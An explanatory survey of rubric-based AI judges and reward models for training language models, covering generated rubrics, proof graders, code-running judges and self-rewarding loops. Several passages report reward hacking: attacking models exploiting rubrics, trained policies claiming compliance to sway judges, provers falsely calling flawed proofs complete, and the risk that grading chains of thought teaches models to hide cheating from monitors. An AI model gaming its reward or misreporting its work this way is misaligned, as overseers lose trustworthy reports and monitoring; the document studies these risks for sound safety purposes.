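In the RubricBench comparison, a generated rubric was at least better than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), working at Meta, found in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that judges did worse with generated rubrics than with none. They tested judges that wrote their own rubrics on JudgeBench, which has difficult pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and on the human-preference part of PPE.

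| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Recursive decomposition | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's score on JudgeBench by almost 13 points, to below chance. Ties may explain part of this. A vague criterion such as "explains the reasoning clearly" is true of both answers, and Shen and colleagues define the judge as preferring an answer only if its total is strictly higher. If they counted ties as errors, an uninformative rubric would score well below 50% without ever favouring the wrong answer. Either way, a rubric that gives good and bad answers the same score is useless as a reward.

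Their remedy, recursive rubric decomposition, works as follows:

1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones.
3. The software discards criteria that favour an answer from Llama 3 8B over one from GPT-4o, on the assumption that the stronger model's answer is better. It also removes duplicates.
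4. The splitting and filtering continue until the software has rejected more than 15 proposals.

Rubrics grow from about 7 criteria to about 20. The remaining danger is that several criteria measure nearly the same thing and count it repeatedly. Shen and colleagues derive a limit on the judge's error rate, which in simplified form is

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−½ × (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw))

Here w holds the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion favours the better answer, and Σ describes how much the criteria's errors vary and overlap. With ten equally good criteria weighted equally, the fraction in the exponent is ten times as large as for one criterion if their errors are independent, but only 1.8 times as large if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The method therefore gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 70.0% with equal weights and 73.3% with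 the adjusted ones, so most of the improvement came from the criteria themselves.

The formula assumes that every criterion favours the better answer more often than not. Comparing a strong model with a weak one tests this only roughly, and could reject a good criterion when the weaker model happens to be right.

### Rubrics for questions that have no answer

A rubric that works for picking the better of two ordinary answers may still fail against an answer designed to exploit it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this with questions that the supplied evidence can't settle. One question is a request for a single, definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and no such probability, so an honest answer has to explain that the figure can't be derived.

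One of Anthropic's Sonnet models wrote a rubric that gave full marks on prevention for an answer of 0.0%, treating the absence of trials as proof that the drug has no effect. An attacking model that could read the rubric answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

The researchers call a rubric exploited when the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one, even though a checking model finds that the attacker's answer breaks a written list of permitted and prohibited claims. Across 150 questions, 8% of the rubrics by Claude Opus 5 and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini were exploited, with nine other models in between. Opus 5 was also the attacker and the checker, which makes its figure harder to interpret. On 45 questions chosen because they had already caused trouble, the rates ran from 36% to 98%. Rubrics built from the lists of permitted claims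 were never exploited on those 45 questions, so a writer that recognises the trap can write a safe rubric.

The exact exploitation rates are unreliable because they vary with the checker. Qin and colleagues kept one model's 45 rubrics, the attacks and the scores fixed and tried three checkers, which gave rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%. The second and third checkers also flagged all 15 attacks that the first one flagged, so those failures are more likely to be real. Adding explicit safety guidance to the rubric writer's instructions didn't solve the problem.

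### Telling an excellent answer from a very good one

*Chasing the Tail* starts from a different weakness, which appears when the policy is already doing well. Suppose training reaches the best possible balance between reward and the drift penalty. The trained policy's probability for an answer is then proportional to

π_start(answer) × exp(r / β)

The exponential concentrates the trained policy on high-scoring answers. If the starting model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's answers come from the top tenth by reward, and less than 1% come from the bottom half. Reversing the order of the entire bottom half would lower the average true quality only from 0.900 to 0.898. Reversing just the top tenth, a fifth as many answers, would lower it to 0.890, about five times the loss. With a smaller β, mistakes at the top would lower the average even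 more.

Rubrics are poor at distinguishing between two very good answers, because both often meet every criterion and tie. The starting model also rarely writes excellent answers, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues took them from stronger models. Training a preference model on a few thousand of these answers didn't help, and the researchers warn that such a model may learn superficial features of the stronger models' writing. A rubric can avoid rewarding those features if its criteria concern only quality.

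Their method scores all the candidate answers with the current rubric and takes the top two. A model then identifies what distinguishes them and uses this to add or revise criteria, and the process repeats with the new rubric. In one example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The model added a criterion that the answer must say urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the two met it.

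The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts with rubrics from each stage. The "good" answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last row uses several strong models.

| Rubric | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 31.6% |
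| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 35.1% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so that one standard applied throughout. HealthBench is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria, and it shows a smaller but steady gain from great answers. In longer training runs, policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains much longer.

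Comparing stronger answers remained difficult. When both answers came from the stronger Qwen3-8B, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time and the refined rubrics 47.9%, counting ties as errors.

### Training a model to write rubrics

Most of these methods leave the rubric writer unchanged. Fine-tuning on human rubrics does change it, but people have to write the examples. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the writer and the judge together, using preference labels instead of human-written rubrics. In this system, Rubric-ARM, one copy of Qwen3-8B reads a prompt and writes a rubric. A second copy reads the prompt, the rubric and two answers, and picks a winner. Both first learn to imitate synthetic examples, then take turns training with GRPO. Each is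 rewarded when the judge's choice matches a preference label, and the judge is also rewarded for addressing every criterion.

Training starts with the judge, because a rubric's reward is mostly noise if the judge can't yet follow rubrics. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy on a set of benchmarks from 74.8% to 72.4%. The same model without training scored 58.9%, and a version trained only by imitation scored 70.1%.

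On a question about whether a thumb war is violent, Rubric-ARM made addressing the thumb war a hard rule and chose correctly. JudgeLRM, another trained judge, chose an answer about armed conflict that never mentioned thumb wars. When Rubric-ARM provided the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model's average score on tests of instruction-following and chat rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 for an earlier reasoning judge.

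People don't write the criteria for Rubric-ARM. Human input comes through the preference labels, and not all of those are human, since the training sources include UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave the ratings. As with judges rewarded only for their verdicts, bad criteria earn full reward if they happen to lead to the labelled winner.

### Attacking a rubric before the policy does

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for a rubric's loopholes before training begins. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. For a question about the capital of France, a rubric might check only that the answer names Paris, so the attacker can add that Paris is in Asia. A judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only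 if the flawed answer loses marks and a reviewing model confirms that the valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of rubric using the same judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote all the rubrics except Rubric-ARM's. The average covers nine sets of answer pairs, including the safety set.

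| Source of the rubric | Average accuracy | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 70.1% | 89.9% |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 72.1% | 80.9% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% | 88.4% |
| Rubric-ARM's writer | 68.5% | 74.1% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% | 91.6% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone did reasonably well here, even on JudgeBench's questions. This test gives half credit for ties, so the result is consistent with the idea that ties caused some of the damage in Meta's experiment. The comparison puts Rubric-ARM at a disadvantage because its small rubric writer was tested without the judge it trained with. Recursive decomposition gained two points overall but lost nine on safety, which suggests that improving a rubric in general can make it worse at judging harm.

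Attacking the rubric matters more than just having answers to look at. Writing answers without trying to exploit the rubric gave an average of 72.8%, and imagining attacks without writing the answers gave 71.7%. Policies trained with RubricArmor's rubrics were the best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

However, the same Gemini model attacks the rubric, confirms the flaws, repairs it and reviews the repair. If the model treats a lack of trials as a probability of zero, it may never flag the ivermectin answer as flawed.

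### How much of the judgement is still human

People may play no part in grading an individual answer. In RubricArmor, models write the criteria, find and fix faults in them, and apply them. People wrote every criterion in Surge's rubrics, but GPT-5-mini still made all the verdicts during training.

On RubricBench, Gemini 3 Flash picked the wrong answer in 42% of pairs with its own criteria and 15% with human ones, which suggests that about two-thirds of its errors on these hard cases came from what it chose to check. Some of the remaining cases are ambiguous, and in others the judge ignored a correct rubric. One such rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that an answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

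People still influence an automated rubric through the instructions they give the model that writes it. Constitutional AI also relied on short human instructions, but those named what the judge should value, such as being less harmful or more honest. In *Chasing the Tail*, the instructions to GPT-4.1 mostly concern form, such as putting one fact in each criterion, avoiding overlap, and assigning weights from 1 to 3. GPT-4.1 decides what a good medical answer must contain, and physicians' judgement enters only when HealthBench scores the finished policy.

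## AI judges for mathematics, science and code

Medical advice needs a judge because no program can mark it. A judge can also help with mathematics and code, because the fixed checks used there can't assess every answer properly. If the known answer is 1/2, a program that compares characters rejects 0.5 and "one half". A proof has no final number to compare. Code can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or hard for others to maintain.

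Pass-or-fail grading is also a problem for long tasks. An agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with tools, may spend hours on a software project. If it goes wrong at the last of a hundred steps, it gets the same zero as an agent that went wrong at the first. A judge that reads the record of the work can give partial credit.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

The simplest judge for mathematics receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs whether the two answers match. If the reference is "x = 2 or x = −2" and the policy writes "the roots are ±2", the judge only has to recognise that these mean the same thing, without solving the problem itself.

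Judging is much easier with the correct answer provided, but errors still add up. DeepSeek-GRM was wrong 8.4% of the time even when given the correct answer, and at that rate a judge would give about 770,000 wrong rewards in a run the size of *DeepSeekMath*'s. A policy can learn to exploit any consistent errors, and some answer judges can accept even a meaningless string as correct.

A reference judge that looks only at the final answer also shares the fixed check's weakness for right answers reached by bad reasoning.

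### Grading proofs

Rewarding models for correct final answers had brought them near-perfect scores in contests that mark only the answer, but they still wrote invalid proofs and often declared them valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by training a grader for proofs, a model to check the grader, and a prover.

The grader receives a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It lists the proof's faults and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. To train it, the researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. If the mathematicians gave a proof s and the grader gave it s′, the grader's reward was

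1 − |s′ − s|

This formula doesn't depend on the list of faults, so a grader could give a flawed proof the right low score for an invented reason and still get the full reward. To prevent this, the mathematicians also rated the grader's written analyses, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the predicted rating, which depends on whether the faults are real and justify the score. The average predicted rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. These ratings come from the same model used in training, so they may somewhat overstate the improvement.

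The prover writes a proof and then an evaluation of it. When the researchers had simply asked a model to do both, it tended to call its proof correct even where the grader easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment as well as good proofs:

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gives itself, and m is the rating of the prover's self-evaluation. The table uses m = 1. A false claim of success would probably get a lower rating, so those two rewards are upper limits.

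| Proof and self-evaluation | s | s′ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, and the prover says so | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps, which the prover admits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps, but the prover claims a complete proof | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw, which the prover admits | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw, but the prover claims a complete proof | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Almost a quarter of the prover's reward is for honesty about its errors. Constitutional AI's principles also included honesty, but Shao and colleagues rewarded it because a prover that can find its own mistakes can fix them.

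As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and took the mathematicians longer to find, so the researchers began labelling new proofs automatically. The grader analysed each proof many times, and the second model voted on whether the reported faults were real. If enough analyses with the lowest score survived the vote, the proof got that score. If no reported fault survived, it got a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

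Mathematicians marked the finished model's contest proofs, so these results don't depend on the grader that trained it. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad it solved four of six and got partial credit for another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

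These scores took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses before the first revision, and then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The model's grading skill helped both as a reward in training and as a guide in this search, and the contest scores don't show how much each use contributed.

A developer can also avoid the AI judge by using a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks proofs mechanically if they are written in a formal language. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six Olympiad problems. The AI grader's advantage is that it can grade proofs written in the ordinary language mathematicians use.

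### Judges that run programs

Language models are poor at counting by reading. In one test case, a user wanted a college recommendation that contained the letter p at least 15 times. One answer had 16 and the other 13. Rubric-ARM's judge, which only reads, preferred the answer with 13 in all six attempts. ReVeR, the system that *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* introduced in October 2026, counted the letters with a one-line program and was right all six times.

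ReVeR's judge receives the instruction, one answer and a rubric. It decides which criteria a program could settle, writes the program in Python, and reads the result before giving its verdicts. Some criteria are hard rules, which an answer either meets or doesn't. The others are principles, such as clarity, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The reward is

hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

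The second part is always less than 1, so clarity cannot make up for a broken rule. In the college example, the answers scored 3.10 and 2.00.

Tools helped judges most when a program could check whether an answer followed the instructions. On pairs of such answers, ReVeR picked the better one 83.3% of the time, compared with 83.0% for TIR-Judge, an earlier judge that also runs code, and 70.8% for the best judge without tools. On difficult reasoning questions, a judge without tools scored 79.9%, ahead of ReVeR's 72.9%, but it has 32 billion parameters and ReVeR has four billion.

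The researchers then used the judges as rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. The policy's average on tests of instruction-following and chat rose from 53.9 to 57.4 with ReVeR and fell to 51.8 with Rubric-ARM. On one test, 56 of the 541 answers from the policy trained with Rubric-ARM ended by explicitly claiming to have followed the instructions, compared with one of the original model's. Such a claim may sway a judge that only reads the answer, but it doesn't affect a tool that counts the words. ReVeR also writes its rubrics differently and scores each answer separately, so its tools may not explain all of the difference.

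### Code that passes its tests

A judge of code receives the request, the proposed change and ideally the test results, and rates the change. The rating can provide information that the tests don't. Suppose a policy writes eight solutions and five pass every test. With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO gives all five the same advantage of +0.77, even if one is clean and another is barely readable, but a judge could rank them.

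If the developer simply adds the two scores, an elegant program that doesn't work could beat a clumsy one that does, as with the wrong dose in the bicarbonate rubric. ReVeR's formula suggests treating the tests as hard rules and using the judge's score only to rank programs that pass the same number of tests.

There is less reason to let a judge replace the tests. DeepSeek-GRM did no better than guessing on code, though newer models may well judge it better. The judge in the RubricBench example also accepted a false claim about what some Java code could do. Running a program can show that such a claim is false, so tools are even more useful for judging code than for judging essays.

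### Rubrics from 100,000 technical documents

Many scientific questions have answers that are neither a number nor a matter of taste. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) built rewards for such questions from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to turn the documents into roughly 100,000 questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria.

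The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sees only the question. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also sees the passage and the rubric. The reward is the usual weighted average of the criterion scores, with partial credit for each criterion. Each training step uses 64 questions with 32 answers each, so the judge marks 2,048 answers.

Bhattarai and colleagues give a statistical reason for marking criteria separately. If each criterion's score has an independent random error with variance τ², the error in the whole reward has variance

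τ² / M, where M = (Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j²

With ten equal weights, M is 10 and the variance falls to a tenth. With Gunjal and colleagues' four weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, M is about 3.5. Errors that the judge makes consistently don't shrink.

On held-out questions, the original model earned 26.1% of the possible reward. A version trained to imitate answers drawn from the same documents earned 41.8%, and the version trained with GRPO earned 71.7%. The same judge scored answers in training and in this test, and the researchers hadn't yet compared its scores with those of people or another judge. They acknowledge that the policy could have learned what this particular judge rewards.

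They also tested the policy on four sets of problems that have known answers and don't come from the documents. GPQA-Diamond is a subset of GPQA Main.

| Test | Original model | After rubric training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 84.53% | 85.44% | 0.91 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.06% | 52.88% | 2.82 |
| GPQA Main (science) | 25.22% | 33.93% | 8.71 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 24.24% | 32.32% | 8.08 |

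This scoring used no judge, so it is better evidence of a real improvement than the 71.7%, but it comes from a single training run. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is 16 more correct answers out of 198, and the two science results share questions.

### What the policy actually learned

The original model scored about 25% on GPQA, which is what guessing gives on four-option questions. Training may have given the 8-billion-parameter model new scientific ability, or it may have taught the model to work through questions carefully and use knowledge it already had. Bhattarai and colleagues expect habits such as precision and step-by-step justification, rather than facts from the documents, to carry over to other tests.

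One way to test whether training added new ability is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. If it sometimes solves the problems that the trained model solves reliably, training mostly made existing ability more reliable. Multiple-choice questions are useless for this test, because 16 random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 99% of the time. The test needs problems like proofs, which are hard to solve by guessing.

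The policy may also have learned from the larger models used in its training. GPT-OSS-120B set the criteria for a good answer, and a judge with access to the source passage scored answers against them. The policy never reads the passage, but it can learn some of the contents over many answers from which statements are rewarded. A developer could test for this by repeating the run with the policy's own starting model as judge. Bhattarai and colleagues tested the version trained by imitation only on their own rubrics, not on GPQA, so the reinforcement learning may have added less to the science scores than the table suggests.

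Shao and colleagues' prover differs because it started from the same model as its grader. The grader was trained on mathematicians' scores, not on a larger model's.

Even a real gain may come from having a judge at all rather than from the rubrics. *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews of research papers, tests this by comparing its case-specific rubrics with direct scoring and with a single rubric shared by every case, much as Gunjal and colleagues did. If either alternative did as well, writing a new rubric for every case would be unnecessary.

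A second judge can show whether a policy has learned only to score well with the first. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a policy to follow complex instructions with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, at a cost of about $12 for 50 steps. They then had GPT-5.4-mini grade answers from the model before and during training. Its grades changed in the same direction as Gemini's, but Rao and Callison-Burch call the check inconclusive because they had generated new answers for the second judge. Giving both judges the same saved answers would have avoided this problem.

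### Whether to reward the reasoning itself

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, reward the working as well as the final answer, using criteria that the policy writes for itself:

1. The policy writes several solutions to a mathematics problem.
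2. The same policy reads the problem and one of its solutions, and proposes criteria for good working, such as avoiding tangents.
3. A separate model, which stays frozen, decides which criteria each chain of thought meets.
4. The training software keeps a criterion only if meeting it goes together with reaching the right answer, with a correlation above 0.2.
5. The policy gets +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus between 0 and 1 for meeting the criteria that remain.

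Suppose four of eight solutions are right. If three right solutions and one wrong one avoid tangents, the correlation between avoiding tangents and being right is 0.5, and the criterion is kept. If two right and two wrong solutions avoid tangents, the correlation is zero and the criterion is dropped. A wrong answer scores at most 0 in total and a right one at least 1, so a wrong answer with tidy working never outranks a right answer. The policy also earns a reward for the share of its criteria that are kept. Without that reward, its criteria became easier to satisfy as training went on.

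Compared with rewarding only the answer, the method raised the average score across seven tests by 1.3 points for an eight-billion-parameter model and by 0.9 points for a four-billion-parameter model. Each model did worse on one of the seven tests.

To check that the criteria were informative, Sheng and colleagues removed the reward for right answers and trained on the chain-of-thought reward alone. Accuracy on two mathematics competitions still rose. When they replaced this reward with random numbers between 0 and 1, accuracy didn't improve, and it dropped suddenly after about 200 steps. So further training with just any reward doesn't explain the gain. But this doesn't show that the policy could have improved without an answer key, because the software still used the right answers to choose the criteria. Keeping criteria at random would have tested whether it could.

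OpenAI's policy is to avoid directly grading chains of thought during training. The company monitors them for signs of misbehaviour, and its post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* calls direct grading one of the clearest risks to that monitoring, because a model may learn to write misleading reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that does not. If a judge marks down chains of thought that mention cheating, the model can raise its reward by cheating without mentioning it.

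Developers have broken this rule by accident. AI graders could see the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models. Redwood Research assessed the evidence that this had not damaged monitoring in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI kept its policy and said it was working on ways to prevent further accidents. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

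Sheng and colleagues' software keeps any criterion that correlates with right answers. Some criteria, such as avoiding tangents, have nothing to do with hiding a plan. But a model probably expresses less doubt when it is right, so the software could also keep a criterion such as "reasons confidently", and the policy could then learn to leave out its doubts. Sheng and colleagues measure accuracy and how informative the criteria are, but not whether the reasoning remains a reliable guide to what the model will do. OpenAI's reassuring result doesn't rule out this risk, because accidental exposure in some training is a much weaker test than deliberately rewarding every chain of thought.

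A gain of about one point doesn't seem to justify that in any model that developers intend to monitor. They can get some of the benefit by having the model set out its argument and its doubts in the final answer, as Shao and colleagues' prover does. A judge can then grade both without seeing the chain of thought.

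## Models that judge themselves or are trained together with their judge

In Sheng and colleagues' method, the policy wrote the criteria for judging its own working, but a separate frozen model judged whether the policy had met them, and the method used known answers to select which criteria to keep. Other researchers have had the model in training do more of the judging. How much it can learn this way depends on how the judge and policy are related and what outside information they receive.

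### Teacher, self and training partner

When the judge is stronger than the policy, training on the judge's verdicts transfers some of its knowledge to the policy, until the policy's answers are as good as the judge can recognise. Much smaller models learned this way from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama did so from GPT-OSS-120B's rubrics.

A model can also judge its own answers, as in Google's experiment on helpful dialogue. The judge then adds no new knowledge, but training can still help, because a model may recognise good answers more reliably than it writes them. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a certain kind of question are right, and that as a judge it accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, are right, so rewarding them improves the policy. But if the model has learned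 something false about the subject, it might accept 20% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Then only 10% of the accepted answers are right, and rewarding them reinforces the mistake.

Developers can also keep training the judge while the policy learns, as Shao and colleagues did with their grader for proofs and Moonshot AI did with the self-critique in its Kimi K2 model. They usually do this because more answers tie under a fixed rubric as the policy improves, and an updated judge can detect finer differences. The risk is that the judge and policy drift together towards answers that only that judge would score highly.

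Human preferences, reference answers and test results can correct both problems because they don't depend on the model's own judgments. Without them, a loop can make a model more consistent and more likely to give the best answers it can already produce, but it can't distinguish a shared misconception from knowledge. Researchers often describe their loops as self-supervised, so it is worth checking what outside information each one still used.

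### One model in both roles

The best-known early attempt is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of how to score answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them itself. Its scoring prompt awarded up to five points, one at a time, starting with a point for relevance and ending with one for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and had the new version write and score the next batch.

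GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate was 9.9% before any self-judged training, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its own judgements also came slightly closer to human rankings. But its average answer more than doubled in length, and AI judges often favour long answers, so the real improvement was probably smaller. The experiment ended before the gains levelled off.

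Later the same year, Wu, Yuan and colleagues argued in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* that such loops saturate quickly because they train the model to answer but not to judge. They also had the model compare its own judgements and trained it on the results. Over four rounds, a Llama 3 8B model's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on a version of the test that adjusts for answer length.

### Writing the rubric before the answer

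In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had the policy write a rubric and then an answer to match it. For one test prompt, the answer had to give advice on a reflective essay, entirely in capitals and in no more than 30 words. A model trained to reason freely noted these requirements and checked its answer, but wrongly concluded that it had met them. The model that wrote a rubric first answered in 16 words, all in capitals.

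The reward has three parts:

reward = 0.3 × R_given + 0.5 × R_own + 0.2 × R_format

R_given is the answer's score on a rubric from a public dataset, and R_own is its score on the rubric that the policy has just written. An obvious way to cheat is to write criteria that any answer would meet. The safeguard is R_format, which depends on the number of criteria, n:

R_format = max(0, 1 − |n − 10| / 5)

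Ten criteria earn the full amount, seven earn 0.4, and five or fifteen earn nothing. The formula depends only on the number of criteria, so ten trivial ones would also earn the full amount.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with different combinations of these rewards and averaged its scores on three tests of instruction-following.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Free reasoning, then reward from given rubrics | 54.01 |
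| Writes its own rubric, no reinforcement learning | 53.22 |
| Writes its own rubric, reward from given rubrics | 56.81 |
| Writes its own rubric, reward from its own rubrics | 57.17 |
| Writes its own rubric, reward from both | 57.88 |

A model's own rubrics were about as good a reward as the given ones. Most of the gap between 57.17 and 54.01 came from writing a rubric first, which the model that scored 54.01 never did. When both models wrote one, their scores differed by only 0.36 points. It is still surprising that the model's own rubrics worked this well, since R_own doesn't measure whether the criteria are the right ones.

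Yu and colleagues explain it by consistency, since training taught the model to follow rubrics it could already write. Before reinforcement learning, its answers often didn't meet them, scoring 58.9 against its own rubrics on one test and 60.2 on another. Training on those rubrics raised the scores to 69.0 and 75.5.

The rubrics themselves got worse when the model was trained on ones it had written. When another model used the rubrics to judge unrelated answers, its accuracy was 71.7% with those written before reinforcement learning, 74.6% with those written after training on given rubrics, and 68.1% with those written after training on the model's own rubrics. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model had turned its rubrics into cues for itself. The fall is also consistent with the criteria becoming easier. On safety questions, accuracy fell with every kind of reward, from 66.2% to between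 58.4% and 61.1%.

The model also relied on other models. It was first trained to imitate 5,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a separately trained judge decided whether each answer met the model's criteria.

### A rubric writer that learns at every step

In *Think-with-Rubrics*, nothing rewarded the policy directly for writing a better rubric. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, trained the rubric writer as well. The policy and the writer are the same Qwen3 model with two small sets of extra parameters, one for each role. At every training step:

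1. The policy writes several answers to a medical question.
2. The writer produces several rubrics for it.
3. A third model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer against every rubric.
4. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics.
5. A rubric's reward is the average of four measures, described below.
6. GRPO updates both roles.

One measure is the standard deviation of the scores a rubric gives to the answers. A rubric that scores four answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gets a reward of 0.22, and one that scores them all 0.9 gets 0. Another measure rewards criteria that differ in meaning. The remaining two use a reference rubric. Physicians wrote the reference rubrics in this training data. One of these measures gives a rubric a higher reward if it resembles the reference, and the other does so if the policy can use the rubric to revise an answer and raise its score on the reference.

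The writer is rewarded for finding something that only some of the answers do well, which pushes the policy to do it every time. The writer gets no reward for failing every answer. Ding and colleagues call this process adversarial, although neither side attacks the other as RubricArmor's attacking model does.

They also tested a version without the reference rubric, in which the writer earned reward for separating the answers, for varied criteria, and for revisions that improved an answer's score on the writer's own rubric. The table shows the results for the four-billion-parameter model. The medical figures are percentages of the available points, MT-Bench is a conversation score out of 10, and FollowBench is the percentage of instructions followed completely.

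| Version | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| After imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Then trained on fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| Then trained with EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| The same, without reference rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

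Removing the references hurt the policy mainly on tests further from its training data. It kept most of its gain on the closest test but fell well below the original model on the other three. The imitation stage had already caused much of that fall. Training without references made it worse, while the full method reversed most or all of it.

DeepSeek-V3.2 also graded the HealthBench answers in the final test, so those scores may partly reflect the kinds of answers this judge tends to score highly. Each result comes from a single run. The full method's advantage over fixed rubrics was smaller on the eight-billion-parameter model (42.3 against 38.3).

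In the version without references, the small model proposes its own criteria, but DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, applies them and gives every verdict. This version therefore still relies on external supervision, although Ding and colleagues describe it as having none.

They also point out that the writer trained without references was good at judging safety. It had gained this ability earlier, in the imitation stage. On RubricBench's safety pairs, the original model's rubrics gave 28.8% accuracy, which rose to 57.5% after imitation. Further training without references lowered accuracy only slightly, to 53.8%, while training with them lowered it to 35.0%. The test has few safety pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

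### Criteria for the answers at hand

The rubric writer in EvoRubrics sees only the question. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University and WeChat also gave the writer the policy's current answers so that it could look for differences among them. The policy writes eight answers, the writer produces weighted yes-or-no criteria for that set, and a frozen judge applies the criteria. Training alternates between updating the writer on the policy's answers and updating the policy on the writer's rubrics, with the other model held fixed each time.

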